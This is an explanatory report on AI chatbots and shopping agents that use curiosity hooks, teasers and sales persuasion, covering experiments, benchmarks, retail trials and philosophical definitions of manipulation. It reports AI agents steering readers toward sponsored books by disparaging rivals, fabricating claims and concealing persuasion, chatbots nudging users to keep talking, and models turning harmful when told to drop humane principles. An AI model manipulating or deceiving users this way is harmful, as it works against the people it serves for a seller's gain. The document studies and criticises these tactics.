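Users don't seem very well protected from hooks that play on fear of missing out. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people aren't very good at detecting manipulation when a chatbot uses this tactic. Yet people who read an exchange with a fictional app rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral reply, though they were no more likely to want to leave the app or criticise it. They may have noticed the tactic and thought it harmless, or the tactic may be easier to notice in someone else's conversation.

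Most of the harm to a company came from the cruder tactics, pleading and force. These made people much more inclined to stop using the app and warn others about it, and more inclined to think someone should sue the company. Such intentions are weak evidence of what real users would do, especially users who have grown attached to a companion.

None of these experiments measured whether people bought anything. If Ivo tried to leave and the shop's agent wrote, "Before you go, there's one more thing about that tent," he might well stay another minute, but whether he bought the tent would presumably depend on what the agent told him next.

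### ChatGPT's teaser endings

Chatbots that people use for information can also end their answers with teasers. On 3 March 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's most-used model, and in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) the company promised smoother conversations with fewer unnecessary dead ends. Users complained on Reddit and elsewhere that ChatGPT kept ending its answers with clickbait. According to the news aggregator Particle.news, some called the endings annoying and thought they were meant to increase engagement, and a few wrote that they had stopped using ChatGPT.

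OpenAI changed the model less than two weeks after its launch. The 16 March entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) announces an update that "reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses", such as "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…".

Some of these phrases are more objectionable than others. If the model says "If you want, I can compare the weights of these tents", Ivo knows exactly what he will get and can ignore the offer. If it says "I can tell you three things that most campers get wrong", he has to ask what they are, although the model could have listed them in the same reply. In the earlier experiments with articles and videos, unfinished teasers made people keener when the content was free. ChatGPT's users could also get the answer free by sending another message, but many were still irritated. One difference is that they saw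 the teasers repeatedly.

The release notes give no cause for the endings. Training the model to avoid dead ends might have led it to end answers with an invitation even when the user had what they needed. Some people may suspect advertising, because OpenAI had begun testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February and longer conversations leave more room for them. Both explanations are guesses, and the timing alone is poor evidence for either. The complaints also don't show what share of users disliked the endings, or whether the endings made conversations longer.

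ChatGPT has since switched to newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, so the March update may not reflect how it ends its answers now.

### Questions users like and questions that make them curious

A chatbot can also end with a question that sounds curious. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions in four public conversation collections by purpose. They call a question curiosity-oriented if it invites the user to look into reasons, assumptions or alternatives, for example "What else might explain this?" They do not claim that the model feels anything.

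Only 17% to 28% of the questions were of this kind. Most of the others asked for details of the task, cleared up a misunderstanding or kept the conversation going, as in "Would you like me to continue?" Borah and colleagues put leading questions such as "Isn't this clearly best?", which a sales agent would have an obvious reason to ask, in a separate category of problematic ones. ChatGPT's teasers would probably count as attempts to keep the conversation going, even though they also open an information gap.

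The researchers then compared what users wrote after curiosity-oriented questions with what they wrote after other questions in similar conversations. In three of the collections, the share of users who showed curiosity in their next message was 9.5 to 13.7 percentage points higher after curiosity-oriented questions. The share differed little in the fourth, where people had written the assistant's replies. A language model judged the messages and agreed with human judges about 90% of the time.

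This doesn't show that the questions made users curious, because a user who is already exploring a subject gives a chatbot more opportunity to ask an interesting question, and the researchers could correct for this only partly. Users were also not consistently more likely to ask something in return. In an analysis of users' next five messages, the difference was slightly negative for the first three, close to zero for the fourth, and 1.4 points in favour of curiosity-oriented questions by the fifth. Borah and colleagues find the last result encouraging, but it could easily be noise.

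They also asked 50 Americans to compare three replies to the same message: a direct answer, an ordinary follow-up question and a curiosity-oriented question. Participants most often preferred the direct answer and thought it the most natural, but they more often chose the curiosity-oriented question as the one that would make them want to keep thinking or asking. An agent that asks more of these questions could therefore get longer conversations from customers who would rather have had an answer, and a shop that measures only conversation length would miss that preference.

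People were more receptive to a chatbot's questions when the user wanted advice on a dilemma, or help with creative work or research, than when the user wanted an explanation. They preferred questions that asked the user to reflect or consider other possibilities, and liked questions about causes least. Borah and colleagues counted a question as useful if it aroused curiosity, the situation called for a follow-up, and it was neither annoying nor unsafe. Of 93 questions, 18 clearly met this standard, 39 clearly didn't, and people disagreed too much about the other 36 to tell.

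Nobody in this study was shopping. If the pattern carries over to shoppers, someone who can't decide what kind of camping holiday they want may welcome a question about it, but Ivo, who only wants to know if the inside of the tent will get wet, would probably prefer an answer.

### Benchmarks and developers' rules

Researchers have begun to score chatbots on whether they try to keep users talking. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to test models for dark patterns, which are designs that get people to act against their own intentions, often for a company's profit. One category is user retention. The 14 models tested, all now old, showed it in 77% of cases on average, from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

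That figure has little to do with curiosity, because Kran and colleagues defined user retention as trying to form a friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. A model could avoid this completely and still end every answer with a cliffhanger. The prompts were also designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably much higher than in ordinary conversations.

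The newer benchmark by Huang and colleagues comes closer because it includes a rule against "engagement hooks", which are any tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. A needless teaser would break this rule. The benchmark uses 969 opening messages and checks the replies against nine rules in all. ChatGPT users wrote a third of the messages, and the rest were adapted from real messages.

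Of the 26 models tested, Grok 4.7, released in September 2026, did best, failing 13.8% of the checks. The earlier Grok 3 failed 67.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%, and the open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba failed about 60%. These rates combine all nine rules, so they don't show how often each model teases. The three rules that models broke most often concerned admitting to being an AI, offering themselves in place of human relationships, and flattery, not engagement hooks.

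The tests cover casual conversation rather than shopping, and Huang and colleagues chose messages that had led older models to break the rules. Models broke the rules more often in a separate set of longer conversations, which suggests that testing only first replies can miss some of the problem. Letting models reason for longer before they answered didn't help.

A chatbot can also encourage people to keep talking when they would be better off stopping. If every answer ends by raising another question, a curious user has no natural place to stop. According to the news site ForkLog, the HumaneBench benchmark found in late 2025 that models nudged people to continue even after hours of conversation, without being told to. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) lists "epistemic rabbit holes" as one of three types of chatbot addiction, alongside escapist roleplay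 and artificial companions.

When OpenAI began testing advertisements, it said that they do not influence ChatGPT's answers, which it optimises for "what's most helpful to you". This rules out favouring an advertiser's product, but whether it rules out teasers depends on how OpenAI measures helpfulness. Continued use can be a reasonable sign that something is useful, and since August OpenAI has ranked ChatGPT's plugins partly by whether people keep using them. Conversation length is a worse sign, because people also send more messages when they can't get an answer.

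Academic researchers have proposed stricter rules. The rules behind the benchmark by Huang and colleagues forbid engagement hooks by default, though an informed adult can override them, for example for role-play. Borah and colleagues ask others not to use their work on curious questions just to make conversations longer.

These rules may give a shop's customers little protection, because the shop writes its own instructions for the model. ForkLog reports that in HumaneBench, 10 of 15 models switched from helpful to harmful behaviour when researchers instructed them to disregard humane principles. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did not. An instruction to tease customers a little is far milder, so even these four models might follow it.

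## How far AI shopping assistants change what people choose

When a seller instructs an AI agent to promote a product, the agent can more than double the share of people who pick it. The best evidence is the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, which tested persuasion in general rather than curiosity. AI agents have also raised sales in real shops, but nobody knows which tactics caused the increase.

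### Five ways to promote a book

Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 US residents who regularly read e-books and had each pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495. The books cost $7.40 on average, but participants expected to get theirs free. A program marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so if promotion had no effect, people would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

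Some participants used a search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest chatted with an agent that showed five books at a time, one of them sponsored. One version of the agent described all five neutrally, and three promoted the sponsored one. Of those three, one also showed a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and another was instructed to avoid raising suspicion.

| Version | Picked a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change after debriefing (points) |
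|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

Chatting instead of searching made little difference by itself, since the 4.4-point gap between the first two versions could easily be chance. The instruction to persuade added another 34 points. All five models were persuasive, and the share of people who picked a sponsored book ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5. Each model's figure comes from only about 80 people, and the differences between models were not clear after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

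Labels lowered the share of people who picked a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had planned for groups just large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, and the result is compatible with anything from a 15-point drop to a 4-point rise, so labels may still help. They also ran the labelled and concealed versions two weeks after the others, so comparing these with plain persuasion assumes that similar people signed up both times. More than half of the people who had both the warning and the labels picked a sponsored book, far more than with neutral chat.

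Few people realised that the agent was favouring sponsored books. The detection score is the percentage of the books a person named as favoured that were sponsored. Most people noticed no bias, which counts as a score of zero. Those who noticed bias after plain persuasion usually named the right books, scoring 80% on average. Some of the 22.3% who reported bias may have been guessing, since 11.7% of people who used the search page also reported it, and their answers were little better than chance.

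With labels, the score may understate what people knew, because they were asked whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Someone who had seen the labels could reasonably have answered no if they didn't think of open advertising as bias. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people may have registered the labels without connecting them to the way the agent was arguing.

### A dollar or the book

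Nobody in the experiment paid for a book, and the closest they came to a purchase was choosing between keeping the book and taking a dollar. About two thirds took the dollar, although the books cost several times as much. In a pilot that offered two dollars, almost everyone took the money. Most participants therefore didn't much want the book they had picked, and it is probably easier to change someone's mind about a free book like that than about a $300 tent.

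People who had talked to a persuasive agent kept their books at least as often as the others, and Salvi and colleagues argue from this that persuasion produced real conviction. This does suggest that the agents weren't talking people into books they disliked. But people in the persuasion groups were no more confident that the book suited them than people who had used the search page, and no more likely to expect to read it within a month.

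The result matters more to a sponsor than to a shop. If people keep sponsored books as often as other books, about 7 of every 100 people who use the search page would keep a sponsored book, compared with 23 of every 100 who talk to the persuasive agent. The sponsor's sales would roughly triple, while the total number of books kept would rise only from 33 to 38 per 100 people, a difference that could be due to chance.

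The researchers then told participants the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. In the plain persuasion group, about 152 of the 404 people had kept their book the first time. Twenty-six of them, or about one in six, now took the dollar, compared with about one in thirteen of those who had kept their book in the search group. Five people in the persuasion group switched from the dollar to the book.

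The drop was just as large among people who had seen labels. Either they had learned less from the labels than from the debriefing, or people disliked hearing that they had been in a study of manipulation, regardless of what they already knew.

After the experiment had ended, the researchers found that they couldn't deliver the books, so they paid participants the retail price instead. This can't have affected anyone's choice.

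### Eleven tactics and no teasers

To find out how the agents persuaded people, two of the researchers read samples of the conversations and grouped what they saw into eleven tactics. The researchers then used three language models to detect these tactics in all 1,207 conversations with persuasive agents, and counted a tactic as present only if all three models detected it. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how much more often people picked a sponsored book when the agent used a tactic entirely in that book's favour than when it treated all the books alike.

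| Tactic | What the agent does | Association (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive amplification | Uses superlatives and emotional language | Not clear |
| Social proof | Cites popularity as a reason to read the book | Not clear |
| Personalisation | Ties the book to the reader's stated tastes | 11.8 |
| Embellishment | States unverifiable praise as fact | Not clear |
| Hard fabrication | Makes false positive claims | Not clear |
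| Sponsorship legitimisation | Presents sponsorship as a sign of quality | Not clear |
| Active hedging | Adds caveats or warnings about a rival book | 20.9 |
| Understated description | Describes a rival book flatly | 18.9 |
| Negative contrast | Compares a rival book unfavourably with another | Not clear |
| Negative embellishment | States unverifiable criticism as fact | Not clear |
| Negative fabrication | Makes false negative claims | Not clear |

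None of the eleven tactics relies on curiosity. The closest is positive amplification, which includes phrases such as "will consume you from the first page", but these praise the book without raising a question about it. Since the researchers based the list on the conversations, they would probably have included teasers if the agents had often used them. But teasers are hard to spot in descriptions of novels, because an ordinary blurb already sets up a story and leaves out the ending. The agents may have made readers curious about all five books without the researchers counting it as a tactic.

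The strongest associations were with hedging about the other books and describing them flatly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the agents' power rested more on diminishing the alternatives than on praising the sponsored book. It makes sense that this could work when people have to pick something. In a common model of choice, each option has a weight for how appealing it is, and the chance of picking it is its share of the total weight. If the sponsored book has weight $s$ and each of the four others has weight $r$, the chance of picking the sponsored one is

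$$\frac{s}{s+4r}.$$

When all five books are equally appealing, a shopper has a 20% chance of choosing the sponsored one. Doubling its appeal raises that chance to 33%, and so does halving the appeal of the other four.

The two methods are no longer equivalent if customers can leave without buying. Suppose a shop has five equally appealing tents, and leaving is as appealing as all five together. Then 50% of customers buy a tent, and 10% buy the sponsored one. If the agent doubles the appeal of the sponsored tent, 18% buy it and the share who buy any tent rises to 55%. If it instead halves the appeal of the others, 12.5% buy the sponsored tent, but the share who buy any tent falls to 37.5%. A shop that owns all five would lose a quarter of its sales. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that an experiment in which everyone must pick a book makes disparagement look more useful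 than it would be to most shops.

A shop could also credit curiosity for a sale that came from making the alternatives sound dull. Suppose the outdoor shop's agent tells Ivo a story about one tent, involving a feature its designer tried to remove, but describes the dome tent he came for only as "a two-person tent". He may lose interest in the dome because its description gives him nothing to wonder about. If he buys the other tent, the shop might credit the story, although a duller account of that tent might have worked equally well beside such a flat description of the dome.

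### Why the associations are not causal

The agents chose their tactics during each conversation, based partly on the reader and the books. A program picked the sponsored book at random, so it was sometimes the best match for the reader's request. In those cases, the agent could honestly warn that the other four were less suitable, and the reader had good reason to pick the sponsored book even without the warning. Hedging about the other four would then be correlated with choosing the sponsored book even if hedging had no effect on the choice. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem and call the results partial associations.

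It is also too early to conclude that disparagement works better than praise. When agents used plain persuasion, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in their descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. Almost every sponsored book was described this way, so there were few conversations without such praise for comparison. Praise could have been very effective and still shown no association. To compare the tactics properly, researchers would have to randomly assign agents to use or avoid each one.

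The concealed version has a similar problem. People picked sponsored books 20.5 points less often than with plain persuasion, and in a statistical model, changes in the agents' tactics accounted for 11.8 of these points. The largest change was that the agents mostly stopped giving rival books flat descriptions. But the researchers had told them to make all the descriptions about equally long, so this change was at least partly due to the instructions and doesn't just show how the models would hide persuasion without them. Descriptions of sponsored books were still 29 words longer on average.

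### An earlier experiment with two novels

AI agents could also steer choices two years earlier. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), Werner, Soraperra and colleagues had 528 people in the United Kingdom spend ten minutes discussing two Haruki Murakami novels with a GPT-4 agent. The agent subtly favoured *Norwegian Wood* for half of the participants and *Kafka on the Shore* for the rest. Participants then said which book they would want to buy, but didn't buy it.

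The share who chose a given book was about 36 points higher when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the other book. This compares two opposite pushes, with no neutral agent as a baseline. If both pushes were equally strong, each moved about 18% of people away from what they would otherwise have chosen. In the later experiment, persuasion beat neutral chat by 34 points, but readers had five or more books to choose from and two different kinds of agent. The rise from 18 to 34 therefore doesn't show that models became twice as persuasive.

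Despite the paper's title, 61% of participants detected the steering. They had a much better chance of noticing it than the readers in the later experiment, because the instructions told them the agent served a seller who preferred to sell certain books, and they could earn a bonus for answering correctly. People who noticed the steering were still more likely to choose the favoured book, though the effect was somewhat weaker than among those who didn't. This agrees with the later result on labels, and with Wasike's finding that people who had learned to recognise clickbait were only slightly less keen on it.

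In one published conversation, an agent was promoting *Norwegian Wood* to a reader who liked fantasy and crime novels, for whom *Kafka on the Shore* was the more obvious choice. The agent warned that *Kafka* leaves some mysteries unresolved and might frustrate someone who prefers neat conclusions. In another conversation, it recommended *Kafka* to a fan of thrillers for its suspense and intrigue. An agent can therefore present the same unanswered questions as a selling point or a drawback, depending on which book it is promoting.

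### AI agents in real shops

Experiments in real shops measure actual payments but give less evidence of how the agent persuaded anyone. The clearest example is *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which reports seven experiments on a large international shopping platform. Two of the researchers consulted for the platform and a third worked there. In one experiment, 44,614 customers tried to ask a question before buying. Two thirds reached an AI chatbot, and the rest got the platform's usual automatic message that no customer service was available.

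Customers who reached the chatbot spent 16.3% more on average. The share who bought something rose from about 6.0% to 7.3%, while the amount each buyer spent did not clearly change. Buyers did not return more products over the following year, and their ratings were no worse.

All these customers already had a question, so the experiment is unusually relevant to curiosity. Those who could get an answer bought more than those who were left wondering, which suggests that a shop may lose sales if it leaves questions open to encourage curious customers to buy. But the customers without an answer may have been annoyed that nobody would help them, which is different from being teased. The platform also didn't share the conversations, so the chatbot may have done anything from giving measurements to pressing people to buy.

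In further comparisons on the same platform, the chatbot performed about as well as human staff. Customers served by the chatbot with human backup spent 11.5% more than those served only by humans, though this difference could be due to chance. Most of the gain over no service therefore seems to come from having customers' questions answered, whether by a chatbot or a person.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a larger and more recent trial that is harder to trust. It tested Javo, a sales agent, on 100 websites between May and September 2026. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to no agent, an agent running on GPT-5.2, or Javo, which received most of them. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). Customers returned 4.0% of orders with Javo and 4.1% without an agent.

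Tannenbaum is chief executive of the company that sells Javo. According to the paper, nobody registered the study in advance and no independent statistician reviewed it. Under the paper's plan, Javo could be up to 10% worse than human staff and still count as equally good, but the results use a limit of 7%.

Javo brought in 10.0% more revenue per visitor than no agent and 16.9% more than the GPT-5.2 agent, so the GPT-5.2 agent apparently brought in about 6% less than no agent (1.100 / 1.169 = 0.94). Such a loss is possible, but it would be odd for one agent to help this much and the other to do harm when both had the same chat window, greeting and product data. The estimates are uncertain enough to allow for no loss.

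Tannenbaum found that Javo did four things more often than the GPT-5.2 agent: ask about customers' needs, match recommendations to those needs, deal with objections and propose a next step. None of these is a curiosity tactic, and the trial didn't vary them at random. Part of Javo's training rewarded messages followed by progress towards a sale over those after which customers stalled or left. This could have encouraged teasers, but the paper gives no count of them.

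Conversation length was again a poor predictor of sales. On sites with human staff, 11.20% of visitors who chatted with a person then bought, booked or left their details, compared with 11.26% of those who chatted with Javo. The typical conversation had nine messages with human staff and eight with Javo.

Hentona, Baba and colleagues (2024), in *User Willingness-aware Sales Talk Dataset*, studied 109 sales chats about fictional earphones. Human sellers pretended to be an automated system, and customers rated how each message affected their willingness to keep talking, share information and buy. The share of messages that made customers more willing to keep talking was almost unrelated to whether they became more interested in buying. However, customers who rated more messages as off-putting tended to gain less interest. This suggests that a seller may do better by avoiding off-putting messages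 than by adding engaging ones, but nobody bought anything, and customers who were hard to please may have disliked both the messages and the earphones.

### A trial of curiosity alone

None of these experiments made some customers curious while keeping everything else the same. Such a trial would be fairly simple for the outdoor shop to run. The shop would pick one tent and one piece of information about it, such as why its designer tried to remove a feature. All customers would see the same price, specifications and photographs, and the same agent would serve them. When a customer opened the chat window, a program would randomly assign them to one of three groups:

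- **Answer at once.** The agent tells the story in its first message, then explains delivery and returns.
- **Deferred but free.** The agent mentions that there is a story, explains delivery and returns, and then tells it.
- **Deferred until payment.** The agent mentions the story and explains delivery and returns, but the story arrives only with the order confirmation.

The first two groups get nearly the same sentences in a different order. If more people buy in the second group, the most likely reason is that they spent a minute wondering about the story. This comparison directly tests Wu's prediction. The third group shows whether a shop gains more by making people pay for the answer. The story should be irrelevant to how well the tent works, because missing information can raise sales even without curiosity.

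The shop, not the model, should write the teaser and the answer. An agent told simply to make customers curious might also praise the tent more warmly or describe the other tents more flatly, as the book-selling agents did. The trial should include several products, in case one story is unusually good or dull. It should also count everyone who opened the window, including those who left before hearing the story. If the teaser drove away impatient customers, leaving them out would make the teaser look better than it was.

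The main outcome would be payment, unlike in the experiments with companion apps, which counted extra messages. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

people per group, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares who buy. If 20% buy when they get the answer at once and 25% buy when the agent defers it, this comes to about 1,090 people per group, or 3,270 in total. Fewer customers buy in most shops, and the effect may be smaller, so a real trial would probably have to be larger.

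| Buy with the answer at once | Buy with the answer deferred | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% | 22% | 6,510 |
| 11.2% | 14% | 2,200 |
| 6% | 7.5% | 4,390 |

The second-to-last row starts from roughly the share of chatting customers who bought, booked or left their details in Tannenbaum's trial. The last row starts from roughly the share of people who bought without the chatbot on the shopping platform. Both rows assume that curiosity raises sales by a quarter. To compare each deferred group with the first group, and to allow for making two comparisons, a shop would need about 1,320 people per group instead of 1,090.

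Returns are harder to study because only buyers can return a tent. If 20% of the 1,090 people in a group bought the tent, there would be 218 buyers. A 4% return rate would then mean about nine returns, far too few for a useful comparison. Detecting a doubling of that rate to 8% would take about 550 buyers, or 2,750 people, per group. Comparing only buyers could also mislead, because a teaser might bring in extra buyers who differ from the rest. A safer measure would be the share of everyone in each group who bought the tent and kept it.

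The shop could measure regret by asking buyers a month later whether they would buy the tent again. It could then explain how the agent had used the story and offer a full refund. A refund on a $300 tent would be a more serious test than a dollar for a free book, and buyers would have had time to use the tent before deciding.

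## When raising curiosity is manipulation

Buyers have little to complain about if they would still buy a product after learning how an agent sold it to them. Otherwise, they may say that the agent manipulated them. Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. Under all the main definitions, it is manipulative to hide a drawback until the customer has paid, but the definitions differ on mystery discounts and on teasers that delay people who are leaving.

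### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

Suppose the outdoor shop's agent is trying to sell Ivo a $300 tent. It persuades him if it gives him reasons he can weigh for himself, for example that the inside stays dry when he pitches the tent in the rain. It lies if it tells him only one is left when it knows the warehouse holds forty.

Deception is broader than lying, because true statements can create false beliefs. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, gives the example of someone who sells a house by stressing that it has needed no repairs for ten years, although it will clearly need plenty within six months. Coercion uses force or threats, usually in the open. If the shop were repairing Ivo's old tent and refused to return it until he bought a new one, he would know why he was giving in.

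Philosophers typically distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). But not every other kind of influence is manipulation. For example, a good suit at a job interview reveals little about how the applicant works, but it would be odd to call wearing one manipulation. Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are more typical examples of manipulation.

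Manipulation may be justified. Sunstein prefers to define it before judging whether it is wrong, since someone might manipulate their spouse into avoiding a serious health risk. A shop can seldom use this excuse, because any manipulation is usually for its own benefit.

### Five cases

The definitions are easier to compare if we apply them to the same tactics. In each case, Ivo is talking to the shop's agent about the $300 tent and has said he wants a tent that needs no upkeep.

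- **A: the plain fact.** Ivo asks about rain. The agent tells him at once that the inner tent stays clipped to the outer one, so the inside stays dry. This is true and new to him.
- **B: the mystery discount.** The shop announces that his basket has earned 20%, 40% or 60% off. He will see which at the checkout, before he pays.
- **C: the hidden drawback.** The agent knows that the seams need resealing every spring, but mentions this only in the order confirmation.
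- **D: the empty teaser.** The agent writes that the tent has a secret its maker has never advertised. There is no secret.
- **E: the goodbye hook.** Ivo writes that he has to catch his bus. The agent replies, "Before you go, there's one more thing about that tent." The one more thing is that it also comes in green. The shop has the agent send this line to everyone who says goodbye, because it keeps people in the chat.

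### Reflection and attention

Sunstein (2015) says in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's ability to reflect and deliberate. Even a true statement can be manipulative. Suppose officials warn people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple unless they change some habit, when the rise is from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. People hear "triple" and get scared before they think about the numbers. Sunstein counts this as mild manipulation, though it might be justified if it saved enough lives.

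Stating the plain fact about the inner tent passes this test, because Sunstein thinks it is hard to complain of manipulation when someone is only informing people. Hiding the drawback fails because Ivo can't reflect on the seams if he hasn't heard about them. The empty teaser also fails, because it leads him to weigh a reason that doesn't exist.

The mystery discount is harder to judge. Ivo will know the price before he pays, so he can still reflect on it. Sunstein also accepts that manipulation can be a form of play and that consent can justify it, but holds that transparency alone can't. Ivo knows there is a mystery, but it is less clear whether he has consented to it, because the shop doesn't offer him the discount any other way. The goodbye hook is also borderline, because it invites a quick reaction but Ivo can still think about his bus.

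These verdicts are borderline because Sunstein's definition uses the word "sufficiently" without specifying how much reflection is enough. Without that word, a friend who recommended something in a cheerful voice would be manipulating people. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that the definition relies on an unstated theory of which influences are appropriate. So two people who disagree about whether a teaser is acceptable will probably also disagree about whether it sufficiently engages Ivo's reflection. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) describes manipulation as influence that fails to respect the victim's capacity for reflective choice, but the same two people could still disagree about what counts as respect.

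Noggle (1996) gives a more detailed standard in *Manipulative Actions*, comparing beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to those relevant to their situation. Desires should match what people believe they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Someone manipulates another person by trying to move one of that person's levers away from what the manipulator thinks is its ideal setting.

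This definition suits curiosity because curiosity directs attention. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, so that she will be too anxious to resist him. Her job matters to her, but it has nothing to do with whose family they should visit. An agent would do something similar if it made Ivo curious about a quarrel between two designers to stop him comparing prices.

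Noggle also counts deliberately omitting relevant facts as manipulation, as when a charity doesn't mention how much of its income it spends on salaries. Hiding the drawback is therefore manipulative even if everything the agent tells Ivo is true. The empty teaser is manipulative because the agent is trying to make him believe something false.

The goodbye hook fits Noggle's description of temptation, which is an attempt to make someone want most to do what they believe they shouldn't. Ivo believes he should leave, and the shop wants him to stay for a fact it knows is trivial. If the agent had stopped him to explain that the tent would arrive too late for his holiday, it would have been giving advice. Whether the mystery discount is manipulation depends on the shop's purpose. It is manipulation if the shop hopes Ivo will be too excited to notice that he can't afford the tent, but not if the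 shop thinks a little suspense is fun and expects him to judge the price sensibly at the checkout.

Noggle judges manipulation by the manipulator's own standards, so on his view a sincere person can't manipulate anyone. He reports an objection from Gillian Brock about an advertiser who sincerely uses non-rational persuasion. He replies that this advertiser isn't manipulating people, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying. But then if two salespeople used the same words on the same customer with the same result, only the cynical one would be a manipulator. This seems too lenient toward sellers who have talked themselves into believing their own pitch. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers prefer an objective standard for what counts as a faulty belief or a bad reason.

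Noggle's entry in the encyclopedia raises another problem, which is that nagging and emotional blackmail seem manipulative even though they needn't trick anyone. Noggle now treats manipulation as getting people to make a mistake, and counts acting against their own better judgement as a mistake. This would also cover Ivo if he stayed for the green tent when he knew he should go.

### Hidden and careless influence

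Another approach focuses on secrecy. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying.

The hidden drawback and the empty teaser are both manipulation, at least until Ivo finds out. He can't examine the seams through a chat window or check whether the maker has a secret. The mystery discount isn't manipulation, because the shop has announced it. Ivo may not notice that he has begun to count on 60%, but he could work that out if he thought about it. The goodbye hook is manipulation if the customer takes it for a helpful afterthought, but not if he sees it as an attempt to delay him.

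The most damaging objection to the secrecy view is that people can manipulate each other openly. Klenk repeats an example by the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. She may understand exactly what he is doing. A defender of the view could reply that she either couldn't resist, and so was coerced, or could resist and was persuaded by a bad reason. But then a blatant guilt trip wouldn't count as manipulation, although it is one of the most familiar examples.

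Klenk also points out that, on the secrecy view, a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride has not manipulated the buyer if the buyer sees through it. Whether the salesman manipulated the buyer would then depend, oddly, on how alert the buyer was. This could encourage governments to teach customers to spot tricks when they should be restraining sellers. Spotting the influence also doesn't always stop it, as Werner and colleagues found with the two Murakami novels.

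Klenk's own definition focuses on the manipulator. Someone manipulates a person if they want the person to do, think or feel something, and choose a method of bringing this about without caring whether it will show the person any reasons for it. A salesman might sincerely think that a tent suits Ivo and still manipulate him, if he would have used any line that worked. The definition therefore covers at least some of the sincere sellers whom Noggle doesn't count as manipulators.

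Klenk applies the definition to notifications from Headspace, a meditation app. The notifications are manipulative if the company sends them to increase use of the app no matter what, but not if it chose them because they show people reasons to meditate. By this test, the goodbye hook is clearly manipulative, since the shop sends the same line whatever comes next. The hidden drawback and the empty teaser are clearly manipulative too. The mystery discount is probably manipulative as well. A discount is a reason to buy, but hiding its size doesn't help Ivo see that reason, and the shop hides it because suspense increases sales.

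The definition may cover too much. Suppose the shop tested ten true facts about the tent and had its agent lead with whichever one sold the most. Even stating the plain fact would then be manipulative if the shop didn't care whether it helped customers choose. Klenk accepts that very many economic transactions may count as manipulative, but replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. That is consistent, but it makes the charge less serious, because a shop could admit to manipulating its customers without admitting that it had harmed them.

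### Where the verdicts differ

None of these philosophers discussed the five cases, so the verdicts in the table are applications of their definitions.

| Case | Sunstein | Noggle | Susser and colleagues | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain fact | No | No | No | No, if the agent chose it to answer Ivo's question |
| B: mystery discount | Borderline | Depends on the shop's purpose | No | Probably, but perhaps harmless |
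| C: hidden drawback | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D: empty teaser | Yes | Yes | Yes, while Ivo believes it | Yes |
| E: goodbye hook | Borderline | Yes | Only if Ivo doesn't see its purpose | Yes |

The accounts differ on the mystery discount. The customer knows the amount is hidden, which matters to Susser and colleagues, but hiding it does nothing to help the customer decide, which matters to Klenk. The encyclopedia describes a view, defended by Marcia Baron, that could explain why most people don't mind such offers. On this view, people should presume that manipulation is wrong, but the presumption can lapse in some settings, such as a game that involves misdirection or a drama that plays on the audience's emotions. A mystery discount resembles a small game, and Ivo learns the result before he spends any money.

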